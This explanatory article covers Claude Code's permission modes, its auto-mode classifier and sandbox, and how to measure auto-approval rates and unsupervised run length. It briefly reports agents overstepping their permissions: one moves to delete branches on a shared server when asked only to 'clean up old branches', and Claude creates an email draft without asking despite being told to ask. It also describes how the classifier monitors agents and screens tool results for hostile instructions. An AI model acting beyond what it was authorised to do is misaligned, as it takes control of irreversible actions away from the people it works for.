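# Permission settings and unsupervised run length in coding and computer-use agents

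## How coding and computer-use agents ask for permission

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as produce text. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A computer-use agent operates a computer through its screen, clicking and typing roughly as a person would. Each of these actions, known as a tool call, could delete a file or send data to a stranger, so agent makers include a setting that determines which calls need a person's approval first. People can make this setting strict or turn it off almost entirely. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has six such settings, which Anthropic calls permission modes.

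Researchers measure how people use these settings because tests of what a model can do don't measure how much people let it do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic contrasts capability tests, which run in an idealised setting with no human interaction or real consequences, with actual use, where agents stop to ask questions and people interrupt them. A person who switches the prompts off lets the agent make many small decisions, such as whether to run a command or overwrite a file. The longer the agent then works before anyone writes to it again, the more of those decisions it makes alone. The share of sessions with prompts off and the length of time between human messages are therefore rough measures of how much decision-making people delegate in practice. Anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard also needs to know how often it happens.

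### One session, from message to stop

The model produces only text, some of which is requests for tool calls, and a surrounding program carries out those requests. Anthropic's guide for developers describes the resulting loop. A person types a message, and the model replies with text, tool calls or both. The program executes any calls and feeds the results back to the model, which replies again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

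In Anthropic's worked example, a person asks the agent to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a code file. The agent runs the project's tests with `npm test`, and three fail. It reads auth.ts and its test file, edits auth.ts, and runs `npm test` again. This time all three pass. The agent then reports the fix in one sentence and stops, having made five tool calls in response to one human message.

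How often the agent asks for permission depends on the mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most edits and commands, so it can read a project file without approval but needs approval to run the tests. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows the prompt for the test command, which contains the command, a short description of its purpose and four possible answers. The person can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about `npm test` commands, say yes and switch to auto mode, or say no. Someone who gives the plain yes every time will see three prompts in the example, for the first test run, the edit and the second test run. Choosing "don't ask again" at the first prompt removes the third. A no without a comment stops the agent immediately, while a no with a typed comment gives the agent a reason and lets it continue working.

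A run is what the agent does between the human message and its next stop. A session is one continuous piece of work, usually made up of several runs. Most studies call a run a "turn", but Anthropic uses that word in two senses. In its developer guide, a turn is one pass through the loop, so the example has four turns. In its 2026 usage study, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it, so the example has one turn.

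A run can end in a clarification stop, when the agent halts to ask the person something, or an interruption, when the person stops the agent. Anthropic explains that pressing Esc in Claude Code cancels the tool call in progress, and the agent then waits for instructions. A person can also type a correction without stopping the agent. The agent reads the message once its current tool calls finish and continues the same run, so a human message in a log does not always mark the end of a run.

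### The six permission modes

The table is based on the September and November 2026 versions of Anthropic's manual page *Choose a permission mode*. The "working folder" is the folder in which the person started the agent, normally the project folder.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to the rest |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual (`default` in settings files) | Reads | Claude Code prompts the person |
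| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Claude Code prompts the person |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that an automatic check approves where auto mode is available | Edits wait until the person approves a plan |
| `auto` | Nearly everything, subject to an automatic check | The check blocks the call |
| `dontAsk` | Only what Manual mode runs freely or the user has approved in advance | Claude Code refuses without prompting |
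| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | A few calls still bring a prompt or a refusal |

Some of the names are misleading. The file commands that `acceptEdits` allows include `rm`, which deletes files, as well as the harmless `mkdir`, which makes a folder. `dontAsk` sounds permissive but is among the strictest of the six, because it refuses any action that would otherwise need approval. Anthropic intends it for automated test servers and other locked-down settings where nobody is present to answer.

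In plan mode, the person approves a plan instead of individual tool calls, so one approval may cover dozens of later calls. The agent first explores the project and writes the plan. The person can then accept it and let the agent proceed in auto mode, accept it but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning.

Bypass mode is the short name for `bypassPermissions`. Users can start it with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. Before their first interactive session in this mode, users see a dialog in which to accept responsibility for what the agent does. A few prompts still appear after that. For instance, if the agent tries to delete the user's home directory and Claude Code recognises the command, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers,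 Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent continues with its other work. Recent versions let users turn off that prompt too.

Users can switch modes during a session by pressing Shift+Tab, so a single session may use several modes. New interactive sessions in the terminal now start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another mode. Anthropic introduced this default in stages from August 2026; before that, these sessions started in Manual mode.

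### Rules, "don't ask again" and sandboxes

A mode sets only the baseline. On top of it users and their employers can write rules for particular tools and commands. An allow-rule lets a kind of call go ahead without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule forbids the call. The scope of an allow-rule depends on its wording: `Bash(git log *)` covers only commands that display a project's history, whereas `Bash(git *)` covers everything the version-control program git can do. (Bash is the shell, the program that executes typed commands.)

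Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code enforces these rules outside the model, so telling the agent "you may push" does not change them. Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass mode. However, they match the text of a command, and Anthropic does not consider them a security boundary around a program.

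Most people probably encounter allow-rules through the "don't ask again" answer, which creates one for them. How long the answer lasts depends on the tool. It is permanent within a project for a given shell command or website, but for file edits it expires with the session. Saved answers accumulate, so a programmer who has worked in one project for months may see few prompts even in Manual mode, because the usual commands are already allowed. Counting only sessions in auto or bypass mode would miss this person.

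A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it is running, whereas rules and modes determine whether it may start. The operating system enforces these limits whatever the command does. In the sandbox built into Anthropic's Claude Code, a shell command can by default write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It cannot contact a website until the address is approved. The sandbox is off unless the user or an administrator turns it on. With its "auto-allow" option, most commands inside it run without a prompt, even in Manual mode, because the sandbox is expected to contain any damage.

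The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for editing files and fetching pages run outside it, as do connections to external services. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work, and points users to a container or virtual machine around the whole agent.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it was meant for developers who could not start a large task and walk away because approval requests kept coming, some of whom had begun skipping all permission checks. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. Claude Code puts each tool call through a fixed sequence.

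Claude Code checks the user's rules first. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule still prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` lets the call through. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every shell command or every Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

When no rule covers an action, Claude Code can read and edit files inside the working folder without review. Anthropic exempts edits because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control. The exemption does not cover certain sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings and shell startup scripts. The agent asks the user for permission the first time it uses its reading tools outside the working folder.

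The remaining actions go to the classifier, except for a few that go straight to the person. In practice, the classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and file changes outside the project. When the agent delegates part of a task to a helper agent, the classifier reviews the assignment beforehand, the helper's calls as it makes them, and the finished work. Of the five calls in the auth.ts example, only the two test runs would go to the classifier. If no rules were in place and nothing was blocked, the person would see no prompts.

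Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews tool calls in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans toward blocking. It then reasons at length about only the calls it flagged, which weeds out many false alarms. The classifier works from the user's messages and the tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the results the tools returned. Anthropic's engineers left out the explanations so that the classifier would judge the agent's actions rather than its justifications, and the results because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions. A separate scan checks the results for such instructions and attaches a warning for the agent if it finds any.

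Anthropic wants the classifier to stop actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own environment. The default list of blocked actions includes running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deploying to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and overwriting a shared project's history. The defaults allow installing software that the project already lists as a requirement and uploading ordinary changes to the project's own repository.

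Whether auto mode should allow an action depends largely on what the user asked for. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a project), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user must have authorised the action itself; a related request is not enough. Users can also tighten the limits in plain words. After a user says "don't push", the classifier treats uploads as forbidden until the user lifts the restriction.

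A block does not normally end the run. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, together with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Approving the action in question switches auto mode back on. Users cannot change either threshold. In a scripted run there may be nobody to ask, and in that case, under the November 2026 documentation, the blocked action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. (Anthropic's earlier account had the program shut down at this point.)

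Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Switching from Manual to auto mode can therefore remove both permission prompts and clarification stops, and both changes may contribute to a longer run.

### No prompt, no check, no person watching

"The agent ran without approval" can describe three different situations, and usage figures are easy to misread when they run together.

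The absence of a prompt means only that nobody had to approve the call by hand. The call may have matched an allow-rule, run inside a sandbox or passed the classifier. In `dontAsk` mode, it may not have run. "Auto-approve" can refer to any arrangement in which calls run without individual approval, but these arrangements provide very different amounts of protection.

Having no check at all is rarer. Bypass mode comes closest, but deny rules still apply there. Some calls also go unchecked in modes that sound careful. In auto mode, an edit to a project file skips the classifier. In Manual mode, a command runs without a new review if the person has already chosen "don't ask again" for that kind of command, perhaps weeks earlier.

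Permission modes do not determine whether a person is watching. A programmer in bypass mode may be reading every line, ready to press Esc. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, which uses auto mode, describes opening three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when needed. Nuro's engineers also leave agents working after they finish for the day. There may be nobody watching those overnight sessions, but the classifier reviews their commands throughout. Usage logs record messages, approvals and interruptions, but not whether anyone was watching, so an "unsupervised" run is only one without human input, even if somebody watched all of it.

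## Choosing what to count

Two analysts could study the same week of Claude Code use, make no mistakes, and still reach very different figures for how often people turn approval off, because they counted different things. Anyone measuring permissions has to choose a unit, when in a session to read the mode, and whether to count saved rules. Anyone measuring run length has to choose where a run ends, what unit to measure it in, which statistic to report, and which sessions to include.

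### Users, sessions or tool calls

In an invented example, four people use a coding agent for a week. One runs seven sessions in bypass mode, which skips approval. The other three each run one session in Manual mode. Bypass mode then accounts for 25% of users but 70% of sessions. If each bypass session contains 30 tool calls and each Manual session contains 10, bypass mode also accounts for 210 of the 240 calls, or 87.5%.

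The share of users suits an employer who wants to know how many people use bypass mode, because one heavy user cannot change it much. It depends on the length of the study, since someone who tried bypass mode once in a year counts as much as someone who always uses it. The share of sessions describes a typical piece of work, and Anthropic used it in its February 2026 study. The share of tool calls comes closest to measuring exposure, because any call could delete the wrong folder. Anthropic found that people who have run more sessions auto-approve more often, so in real data the share of sessions will probably exceed the share of users, as it does here.

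A session does not always correspond to one conversation. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, a guide for organisations collecting their own Claude Code records, explains that the `/clear` command gives a conversation a new session number, while resuming an old session normally keeps the old one. Opening the program's dashboard of agents also adds one to the session count, even though no conversation takes place there.

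A different problem with counting tool calls is that many never need approval. In the auth.ts example, two of the five calls were file reads, which need no approval in Manual mode, so 40% of the calls ran without approval even though the person had not turned off any prompts. Answering "don't ask again" for the test command raises that to 60%. A fairer denominator would be the three calls that trigger a prompt in Manual mode when no rules are in place, but identifying them requires detailed logs.

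### Which mode, and whether rules count

The permission mode at the start of a session is easy to record, but it partly reflects the developer's default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 of Claude Code extended the auto-mode default from four subscription plans to all plans. The share of sessions starting in auto mode would jump at that update even if no user had changed the setting.

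Counting every session that ever used a mode includes people who switch partway through, but it treats a session with one command in bypass mode the same as a session spent entirely in it. The best solution, where the data allow it, is to label each tool call with the mode in force when it ran. The telemetry (usage data a program sends out as it runs) that Anthropic lets customers export includes an event for each mode change, with the old mode, the new one and usually the trigger. Some of these changes are not the user's choice, because an automatic check can also refuse auto mode. A session that stays in its starting mode produces no such event.

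Counting formal permission modes is unambiguous and makes comparison over time simple, but it misses people whose allow-rules have already removed most of their prompts. Measuring the effect, such as the share of sessions in which nobody answered a prompt, is closer to what most readers want to know. However, that share also includes short sessions in which the agent only read files and needed no approval.

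Even a precise record of settings may not match what the agent does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested whether each permission setting in several agents held while the agents carried out tasks. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although it had been told to always ask. In Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, an old task kept its permission to delete files after a new task began, contrary to the on-screen warning. These walkthroughs of individual products don't show how often such failures happen, but they are a reason to prefer records of actual permission prompts when those are available.

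### Where a run begins and ends

Studies differ on whether a question from the agent ends a run. Anthropic's February study counts it as a stop. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding-agent sessions, ends a turn only when the agent gives its response, so a question in the middle doesn't break it. Suppose an agent works for six minutes, asks a question, gets an answer and works for six more. Anthropic's method would count two six-minute runs, while the SWE-chat method would count one run of at least twelve minutes.

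*Trace Atlas*, from SyFI, a University of Washington research group, defines a run unusually precisely, as the time from the user message that starts the agent to the agent's last output before the next user message. This includes time spent waiting for tools and excludes the time the person spends reading and thinking afterwards. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by an engineering-analytics company, works in whole minutes and defines a turn as a stretch of agent activity between minutes of human activity. Its formula adds one minute to every turn, so the result is never less than a minute, which makes the formula unsuitable for studies of short runs.

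All these definitions require recognising human messages, which logs label unreliably. *RealSWE* (2026) examined the first user request in a set of SWE-chat sessions and found that more than half contained text written by an agent or inserted by a tool. Most of the agent-written ones were plans from Claude Code's plan mode. Claude Code's telemetry also logs a "user prompt" event when the program starts a turn by itself. Taking these labels at face value overcounts human messages, which makes people seem more involved and runs seem shorter than they are.

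### Tool calls, minutes or human interventions

Counting tool calls measures actions, so the result doesn't depend on how fast the model writes or whether the person is away. But calls vary in size. One shell command may list a folder, and another may rebuild a whole project. Products also divide work into calls differently. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often uses a tool called `write_stdin` just to wait for an earlier command to finish. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Code and Codex logs, found that this tool made up about 61,000 of 253,000 timed Codex calls. Nearly a quarter of the Codex calls in that sample may therefore have involved little more than waiting or passing input to a running program.

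Counting human interventions is the most direct way to measure how often a person steps in, but the measurer has to decide whether approvals, corrections and new requests all count, and whether to divide the total by runs, sessions or hours. Jellyfish Research could not tell from its data whether a person had interrupted the agent or merely added context. A low count could mean either that the agent needed no help or that nobody was watching.

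Minutes are the easiest of the three to understand, and they are what a manager wants when asking how long an agent can be left alone, but they are also the easiest to distort.

Subagents, or helper agents, can make a run shorter than the total time its agents spend working. In an invented example, an agent plans for two minutes and then starts three helpers that each work for ten minutes in parallel. The run lasts 12 minutes but contains 32 minutes of agent work. If one agent had done everything in sequence, the run would have lasted 32 minutes, even though no more work had been delegated. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent gave at least one task to a subagent.

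Faster models also shorten runs. Anthropic cites a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast as the same model's normal mode. The effect on run length is smaller because tools don't speed up with the model. In *TraceLab*, the model's own output took about 41% of response time and tools about 60%, with some overlap. On those proportions, a 2.5-fold speed-up would shorten runs by roughly a quarter, with the agent doing the same work.

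Slow tools have the opposite effect. Zhu and colleagues found that calls longer than a minute made up only 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test system and another that resumed every ten minutes to check on something. The length of such runs reflects a company's test servers much more than trust in agents.

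Waiting at a permission prompt is the most awkward distortion because it is largest where people supervise most. If waiting counts toward run length, turning the prompts off can make runs look shorter. For example, if the auth.ts repair needs two minutes of work, the run would last two minutes in auto mode, but 32 minutes in Manual mode if the second prompt appeared just as the programmer left for a half-hour lunch.

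Anthropic's February 2026 study probably counts time spent waiting at permission prompts. In that study, a permission prompt does not end a turn, and a footnote describes the results as actual elapsed time. The main text mentions no deduction for prompts, but the operational details are in a separate appendix, so the inclusion of waiting time is likely but not settled.

It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. Codex logs record both how long a tool call took overall and how long the command itself ran. SyFI's *TraceLab* site reports that the difference between the two made up 21.7% of tool time in its larger public dataset. That is an upper limit on approval delays for those users, since the difference also includes start-up time and scheduling. The typical gap was only 0.16 seconds, and a few long gaps made up much of the total. Organisations that use Claude Code can measure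 the wait directly, because its optional tracing records the wait for a permission decision separately from the tool's running time.

Session length is a poor substitute for any of this. In *TraceLab*, people spent 92.3% of session time reading, thinking or away. Capping each pause at one hour lowered that share to 64.3%. Baumann and colleagues exclude every idle period over two minutes from session time, so session lengths from the two studies are not comparable.

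### Median, mean or extreme percentile

In an invented set of 20 runs, 18 last one minute, one lasts 10 minutes and one lasts 52. The median is one minute and the mean is four minutes, though no run lasts close to four minutes. The two longest runs take up 62 of the 80 minutes, so 10% of the runs account for 77.5% of agent time.

The median shows how long a run usually lasts after someone presses Enter. A median of one minute would stay the same even if the longest run lasted all night. The mean is useful for estimating totals, such as how many hours of agent work 10,000 runs will produce, but a few stuck sessions can raise it substantially. For questions about oversight, the share of agent time spent in runs longer than some limit may be more useful than either, but studies seldom report it.

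An extreme percentile shows what the most ambitious users do, but estimating it takes a lot of data because only one run in a thousand exceeds the 99.9th percentile. Zhu and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions with an average of 9.2 user requests each, or roughly 39,000 requests. A 99.9th percentile from their data would depend on the longest 39 or so runs, which could all have come from a handful of people.

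Percentiles also shift when the mix of users changes. If newcomers add 20 more one-minute runs to the invented set, the share of runs longer than a minute falls from 10% to 5% and the mean drops to 2.5 minutes, even though the long runs are as long as before. Anthropic suggests this is one reason Claude Code's longest turns became somewhat shorter in early 2026, when its user base doubled.

### Interactive, scheduled and scripted runs

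Most published figures cover interactive sessions, in which a person types to the agent. This restriction suits a study of permission choices, because an agent started by a script has nobody to ask for permission, but it is less suitable for measuring how much agent work happens without people. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, describes the non-interactive use it left out as "a substantial share of activity".

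Pooling sessions started by people with automated ones is worse than leaving one kind out, because a company could make its staff appear far more trusting just by adding a thousand nightly jobs. Jellyfish Research did not separate the two because its data had no direct field for how a session started. It is safest to report both, in separate rows.

### What each kind of data can show

| Data | What it shows well | What it misses |
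| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Company telemetry | Use across a whole product | Rival products; outsiders cannot check it |
| Customers' exported telemetry | Individual permission decisions and mode changes | Organisations that do not collect or share it |
| Opt-in public logs | Whole sessions that anyone can recount | Most private company work |
| Settings files | The exact wording of rules and default modes | What people actually ran |
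| Surveys | Motives, habits and several products at once | Precise counts and durations |

Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but when other companies' agents use its models, it cannot reliably group their requests into sessions. For those agents it sampled individual tool calls, so an agent that made 200 calls had 200 times the chance of appearing as an agent that made one. It also used Claude to judge whether a person was involved. In manual checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the resulting shares of human involvement as upper limits.

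Customers' exported telemetry shows who or what decided each tool call. When a person answers a prompt, the record distinguishes a one-time yes from a "don't ask again". When nobody was asked, the source is usually "config", which could mean a permission mode, an allow-rule, an earlier answer or a tool that never needs approval. Anthropic's data can show how many prompts people answered, but this field alone cannot show why the other calls produced no prompt. Anthropic exports the same kind of event from Claude Cowork.

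Public logs are the only large source that outsiders can reanalyse, but they cover a narrow set of users. Baumann and colleagues drew on developers who chose to install a logging tool from Entire.io and share their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. If someone discards everything the agent did, the session never reaches the dataset. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a broader sample, combining 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, but the SpecStory sessions also came from public projects. The public TraceLab dataset has 8,058 sessions from only 52 users, according to SyFI, so one person changing their habits would move a share of users by about two percentage points. It also omits explicit approval events, though the original logs contain the permission mode.

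Settings files are good evidence about rules but not about modes, because a user can start bypass mode with a launch flag, which leaves no trace in the file, or change modes with a keystroke. A broad allow-rule in a shared project may also have been added by someone who stopped using the agent months ago.

Researchers can use surveys to find out whether people were watching while the agent worked, which they cannot tell from the logs. But people are unlikely to remember how long their median run lasted, and "auto-approve" may mean bypass mode to one respondent and a single saved rule to another.

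### A checklist for published figures

- Is the percentage a share of users, sessions or tool calls, and over what period?
- Does "auto-approve" mean bypass mode alone, or also auto mode, sandboxes and allow-rules?
- Did the measurer read the mode at the start or throughout, and what was the default then?
- What ends a run, and do waits for approval or slow tools count?
- Is the run length a median, a mean or an extreme percentile, and how many runs lie above it?
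- Are scheduled and scripted runs in the figure?
- Who supplied the data, who is missing from it, and can anyone else check it?

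## How often Claude Code users turn approval off

Anthropic has published two sets of figures, both from its own records, on how often people let Claude Code work without asking them first. In the February 2026 set, new users ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approve, while people who had used the program hundreds of times did so in over 40% of theirs. In the June 2026 set, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Two months after the June figures, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, so any later figures of this kind would mean something different.

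### The February 2026 study

In its February study, Anthropic measured auto-approval only in interactive Claude Code sessions by users who signed up after 19 September 2025. This cutoff presumably let the analysts count each user's sessions from the first one. It also excluded the earliest adopters, who had more time to change their settings.

People who had run fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%.

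The graph's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each doubling in the number of sessions takes up the same width. Going from 50 to 750 sessions is a little under four doublings. If the share climbed evenly along that axis, it rose by about five points per doubling, and half of the rise had happened by about the 194th session. Anthropic also smoothed the line with LOWESS, which fits a short line to the data around each point and joins up the results, so sudden changes in the raw data look gentler on the graph.

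It is also not fully clear which sessions count as "full auto-approve". The graph's caption describes people letting Claude run "without any manual approval". Auto mode did not exist yet, so the figure cannot include it. In March 2026 Anthropic named the sandbox and the flag that starts bypass mode as two ways people had been avoiding prompts. Bypass sessions almost certainly count as full auto-approve. The study's main text does not specify whether a Manual session also counts if a sandbox or allow-rules had removed every prompt.

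### Whether the rise shows growing trust

The gradual rise is weak evidence for Anthropic's interpretation, "a steady accumulation of trust", because the average can rise gradually even if no individual user changes gradually. If ten users each turned on bypass mode abruptly and left it on, but one did so at session 20, another at session 60 and another at session 150, the average would rise in small steps, and smoothing would remove the steps.

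Some of these people may simply have disliked the default, which was still manual mode. Newcomers may take weeks to learn that a flag turns the prompts off. Someone who would have turned them off on the first day, had they known how, then looks like a person whose trust has grown. Anthropic concedes that part of the shift may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences, and adds in a footnote that the default pushed new users towards approving each action. The 20% figure for newcomers also supports this explanation, because many people had turned the prompts off before they could have learned much about where Claude Code goes wrong, though some of them may have known other agents.

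Five weeks after the February study, Anthropic's engineers gave a different explanation for the same behaviour. They wrote that repeated approvals lead to "approval fatigue", and presented the bypass flag as one way to avoid it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the payroll company Gusto later adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. Both trust and fatigue build up with experience, so both explanations predict that users will turn approval off more often as they gain experience. But they predict different triggers. If trust is the cause, users should turn prompts off after a run of good results and perhaps bring them back after a bad mistake. If fatigue is the cause, they should turn prompts off after sessions with a lot of them, however well the agent did. Anthropic has the records to check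 this, but the February study does not report the comparison.

The curve could also rise because less committed users drop out. Suppose 100 people start using Claude Code, of whom 20 auto-approve every session and 80 never do, and nobody changes their habit. If all 20 auto-approvers reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, auto-approvers make up 40% of the 50 who remain. For dropout to explain the whole rise, auto-approvers would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions. If they were 1.5 times as likely, their share would rise from 20% to about 27%, roughly a third of the rise in the study.

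A gap of that smaller size seems quite plausible. Only 152 days passed between 19 September and the study's publication on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. Auto-approval also makes a high count easier to reach, because a person who doesn't have to answer prompts can run several sessions at once. Part of the link between the two may therefore come from auto-approval raising session counts.

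Session number is also tied to calendar time. Nobody in this group could have run a 750th session in September, but people ran their first sessions throughout the period. If everyone, including beginners, had become more willing to auto-approve as the product improved over the winter, that would also have made the curve slope upwards.

The trust explanation could still be right. Dropout would need a large effect to explain the whole rise, and some users probably did change their habits over hundreds of sessions. But the published curve compares people at different levels of use, so it cannot show how much any one person changed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised it as more experienced users giving Claude Code more autonomy, which is accurate if read as a comparison between users rather than a description of how a typical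 user changes.

Looking at the first 50 sessions of people who later reached 750 would settle whether the rise comes from dropout or from people changing their behavior. If they were already auto-approving close to 40% of the time, dropout explains most of the rise. If they began at 20%, they changed. Anthropic can make this comparison because it can link a person's sessions in Claude Code. A random sample with only a few sessions per person would not be enough. Anthropic's later study, for example, covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, or fewer than two sessions each.

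### The June 2026 settings figures

The June figures appear in Anthropic's announcement of 7 August 2026 that made auto mode the default. Anthropic was arguing that people had already stopped reviewing commands one by one, so it had a reason to choose figures that supported that claim. It gave no sample sizes or margins of error for them.

| Figure | Share of what | What counts |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
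| 25% | Interactive sessions | The session starts in bypass mode |
| 62% | Users | The person has used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users | The person has manually created a shell allow-rule |
| 5% | Probably active command-line users | A rule allows any shell command |
| 43% | Probably active command-line users | A rule allows an interpreter such as Python |

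The 25% is the only one of the five that describes how sessions ran. It covers only the mode at the start.

Saying that 62% of users have turned approval off would be a serious overstatement, because the figure combines two very different habits. It counts someone who once told Claude Code not to ask again about `npm test` the same as someone who runs every session in bypass mode. Anthropic does not publish separate figures for the two. The figure also has no time window, so it will tend to grow the longer people use Claude Code.

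It is less certain what the 5% and the 43% are shares of. On the most natural reading, both are shares of active command-line users, so 48% of those users have written a very broad allow-rule, which lets the agent do almost anything. Only 1.5% would then have written allow-rules without including a very broad one, so about 97% of rule-writers would have a very broad rule. That is surprisingly high. Perhaps people use the "don't ask again" button for narrow rules and write one by hand only when they want something wider. If the two percentages are shares of rule-writers instead, about 24% of active command-line users have very broad rules. Given this ambiguity, it is safer to quote Anthropic's wording along with the number.

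Anthropic treats an interpreter rule as practically the same as permission for any command, which is about right for safety purposes. An interpreter runs programs written in a language such as Python, and a Python program can delete files or contact a website. The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent put such a program into a single command and run it without a prompt. However, the two kinds of rule lead to quite different numbers of prompts. In Manual mode, a person whose only rule is the Python one still has to approve `npm test` and most file edits. The 43% therefore measures how much an agent could do without asking, but it is a poor guide to how often people see a prompt.

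The percentages can't be added together either. If the 62% and the 49.5% were shares of the same group of users, at least 11.5% of that group would be counted in both, and anywhere from 62% to 100% would be counted in at least one. They may also be shares of different groups, since Anthropic refers to "users" in one case and "active CLI users" (people using the command-line version) in the other.

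Anthropic also reports that "that share" is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but it is unclear which share this means. It could be the 49.5% with any manually created rule, the 43% with an interpreter rule, or the 48% with either kind of very broad rule. The 49.5% is most likely because it is the main subject of the sentence, though the 43% is the nearest number. Whichever it is, growth of one point a week cannot last, because 49.5% would reach 100% within a year. Rules also stay in a settings file until someone deletes them, so the share of continuing users who have written one tends to rise over time.

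### Why the February and June figures do not form a series

The February and June figures don't show whether auto-approval became more or less common. Anthropic's February article gives shares of 20% and 40% for users at two levels of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. It gives no overall share to compare with June's 25%, which covers interactive sessions in general, regardless of when the user signed up.

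The June figure was also measured differently, since it leaves out sessions that switched to bypass mode after they started. More importantly, auto mode was available by then. Someone who switched from bypass mode to auto mode in April is no longer counted in the 25%, although they still see very few prompts. The bypass share could therefore fall while the share of sessions that run without a person's approval rises.

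Even with identical definitions, an overall share can move when nobody changes. Suppose new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%. If each group runs half of all sessions, the total is 30%. Now a wave of newcomers arrives, and the mix becomes 75% new and 25% experienced:

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%

The total has dropped by five points, and every person is behaving exactly as before.

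The same shift can hide a real increase. If the rate rises to 22% among new users and 45% among experienced users, the total with the 75/25 mix is 27.75%. That is below the original 30%, even though both groups auto-approve more often.

Such shifts matter in practice because Claude Code's user base doubled in early 2026. Their size depends on newcomers' share of sessions, which can be far smaller than their share of users. An analyst can avoid the problem by publishing a separate rate for each level of experience, or by recalculating the later total with the earlier mix. In the example with the hidden increase, recalculating with the original 50/50 mix gives 33.5%, which reveals the rise.

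### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic first offered a preview of auto mode in March 2026, on the Team plan, and extended it to the individual Pro plan in May. Users had to opt in until August, when the default began to change in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Where auto mode became the default |
| :--- | :--- |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions through third-party providers, or with telemetry off |
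| 28 September | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
| Late October | New sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

Anthropic's current manual and *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026), a blog post of 28 September, both tie the change in the terminal and VS Code (a widely used code editor) to version 2.1.283. Anthropic's changelog, however, spreads the change over the releases of 25 and 28 September, and only the second entry mentions every plan. The 25 September entry also reverses something introduced in version 2.1.282, so version 2.1.283 must have been out by then. Before-and-after comparisons are safest if they treat 25 to 28 September as the break and leave out those days. Because people install updates at different times, the effect in usage data would spread over a longer period.

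The late October date comes from Anthropic's 22 October update to its announcement, which set the rollout for the following week. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise customers' administrators before changing their organisations' default.

None of these changes overrode a setting that someone had already fixed. In August, people who had chosen a different default could be asked once whether they wanted to switch, and nothing changed for anyone with a pinned default. The new default applied to everybody else. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) notes that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Vonk had deliberately moved all work into auto mode by June, but a count of sessions by mode does not distinguish those sessions from the sessions of someone who installed the program in September and never opened the settings.

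### Reading the figures after the change

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Before the change, 25 of every 100 sessions run in bypass mode, 10 in auto mode, and 65 in Manual mode. In 15 of the Manual sessions the user wants the prompts, and in the other 50 the user has never touched the setting. After the change, those 50 sessions start in auto mode, so the number that run without asking for routine approvals rises from 35 to 85, even though no user has changed a setting.

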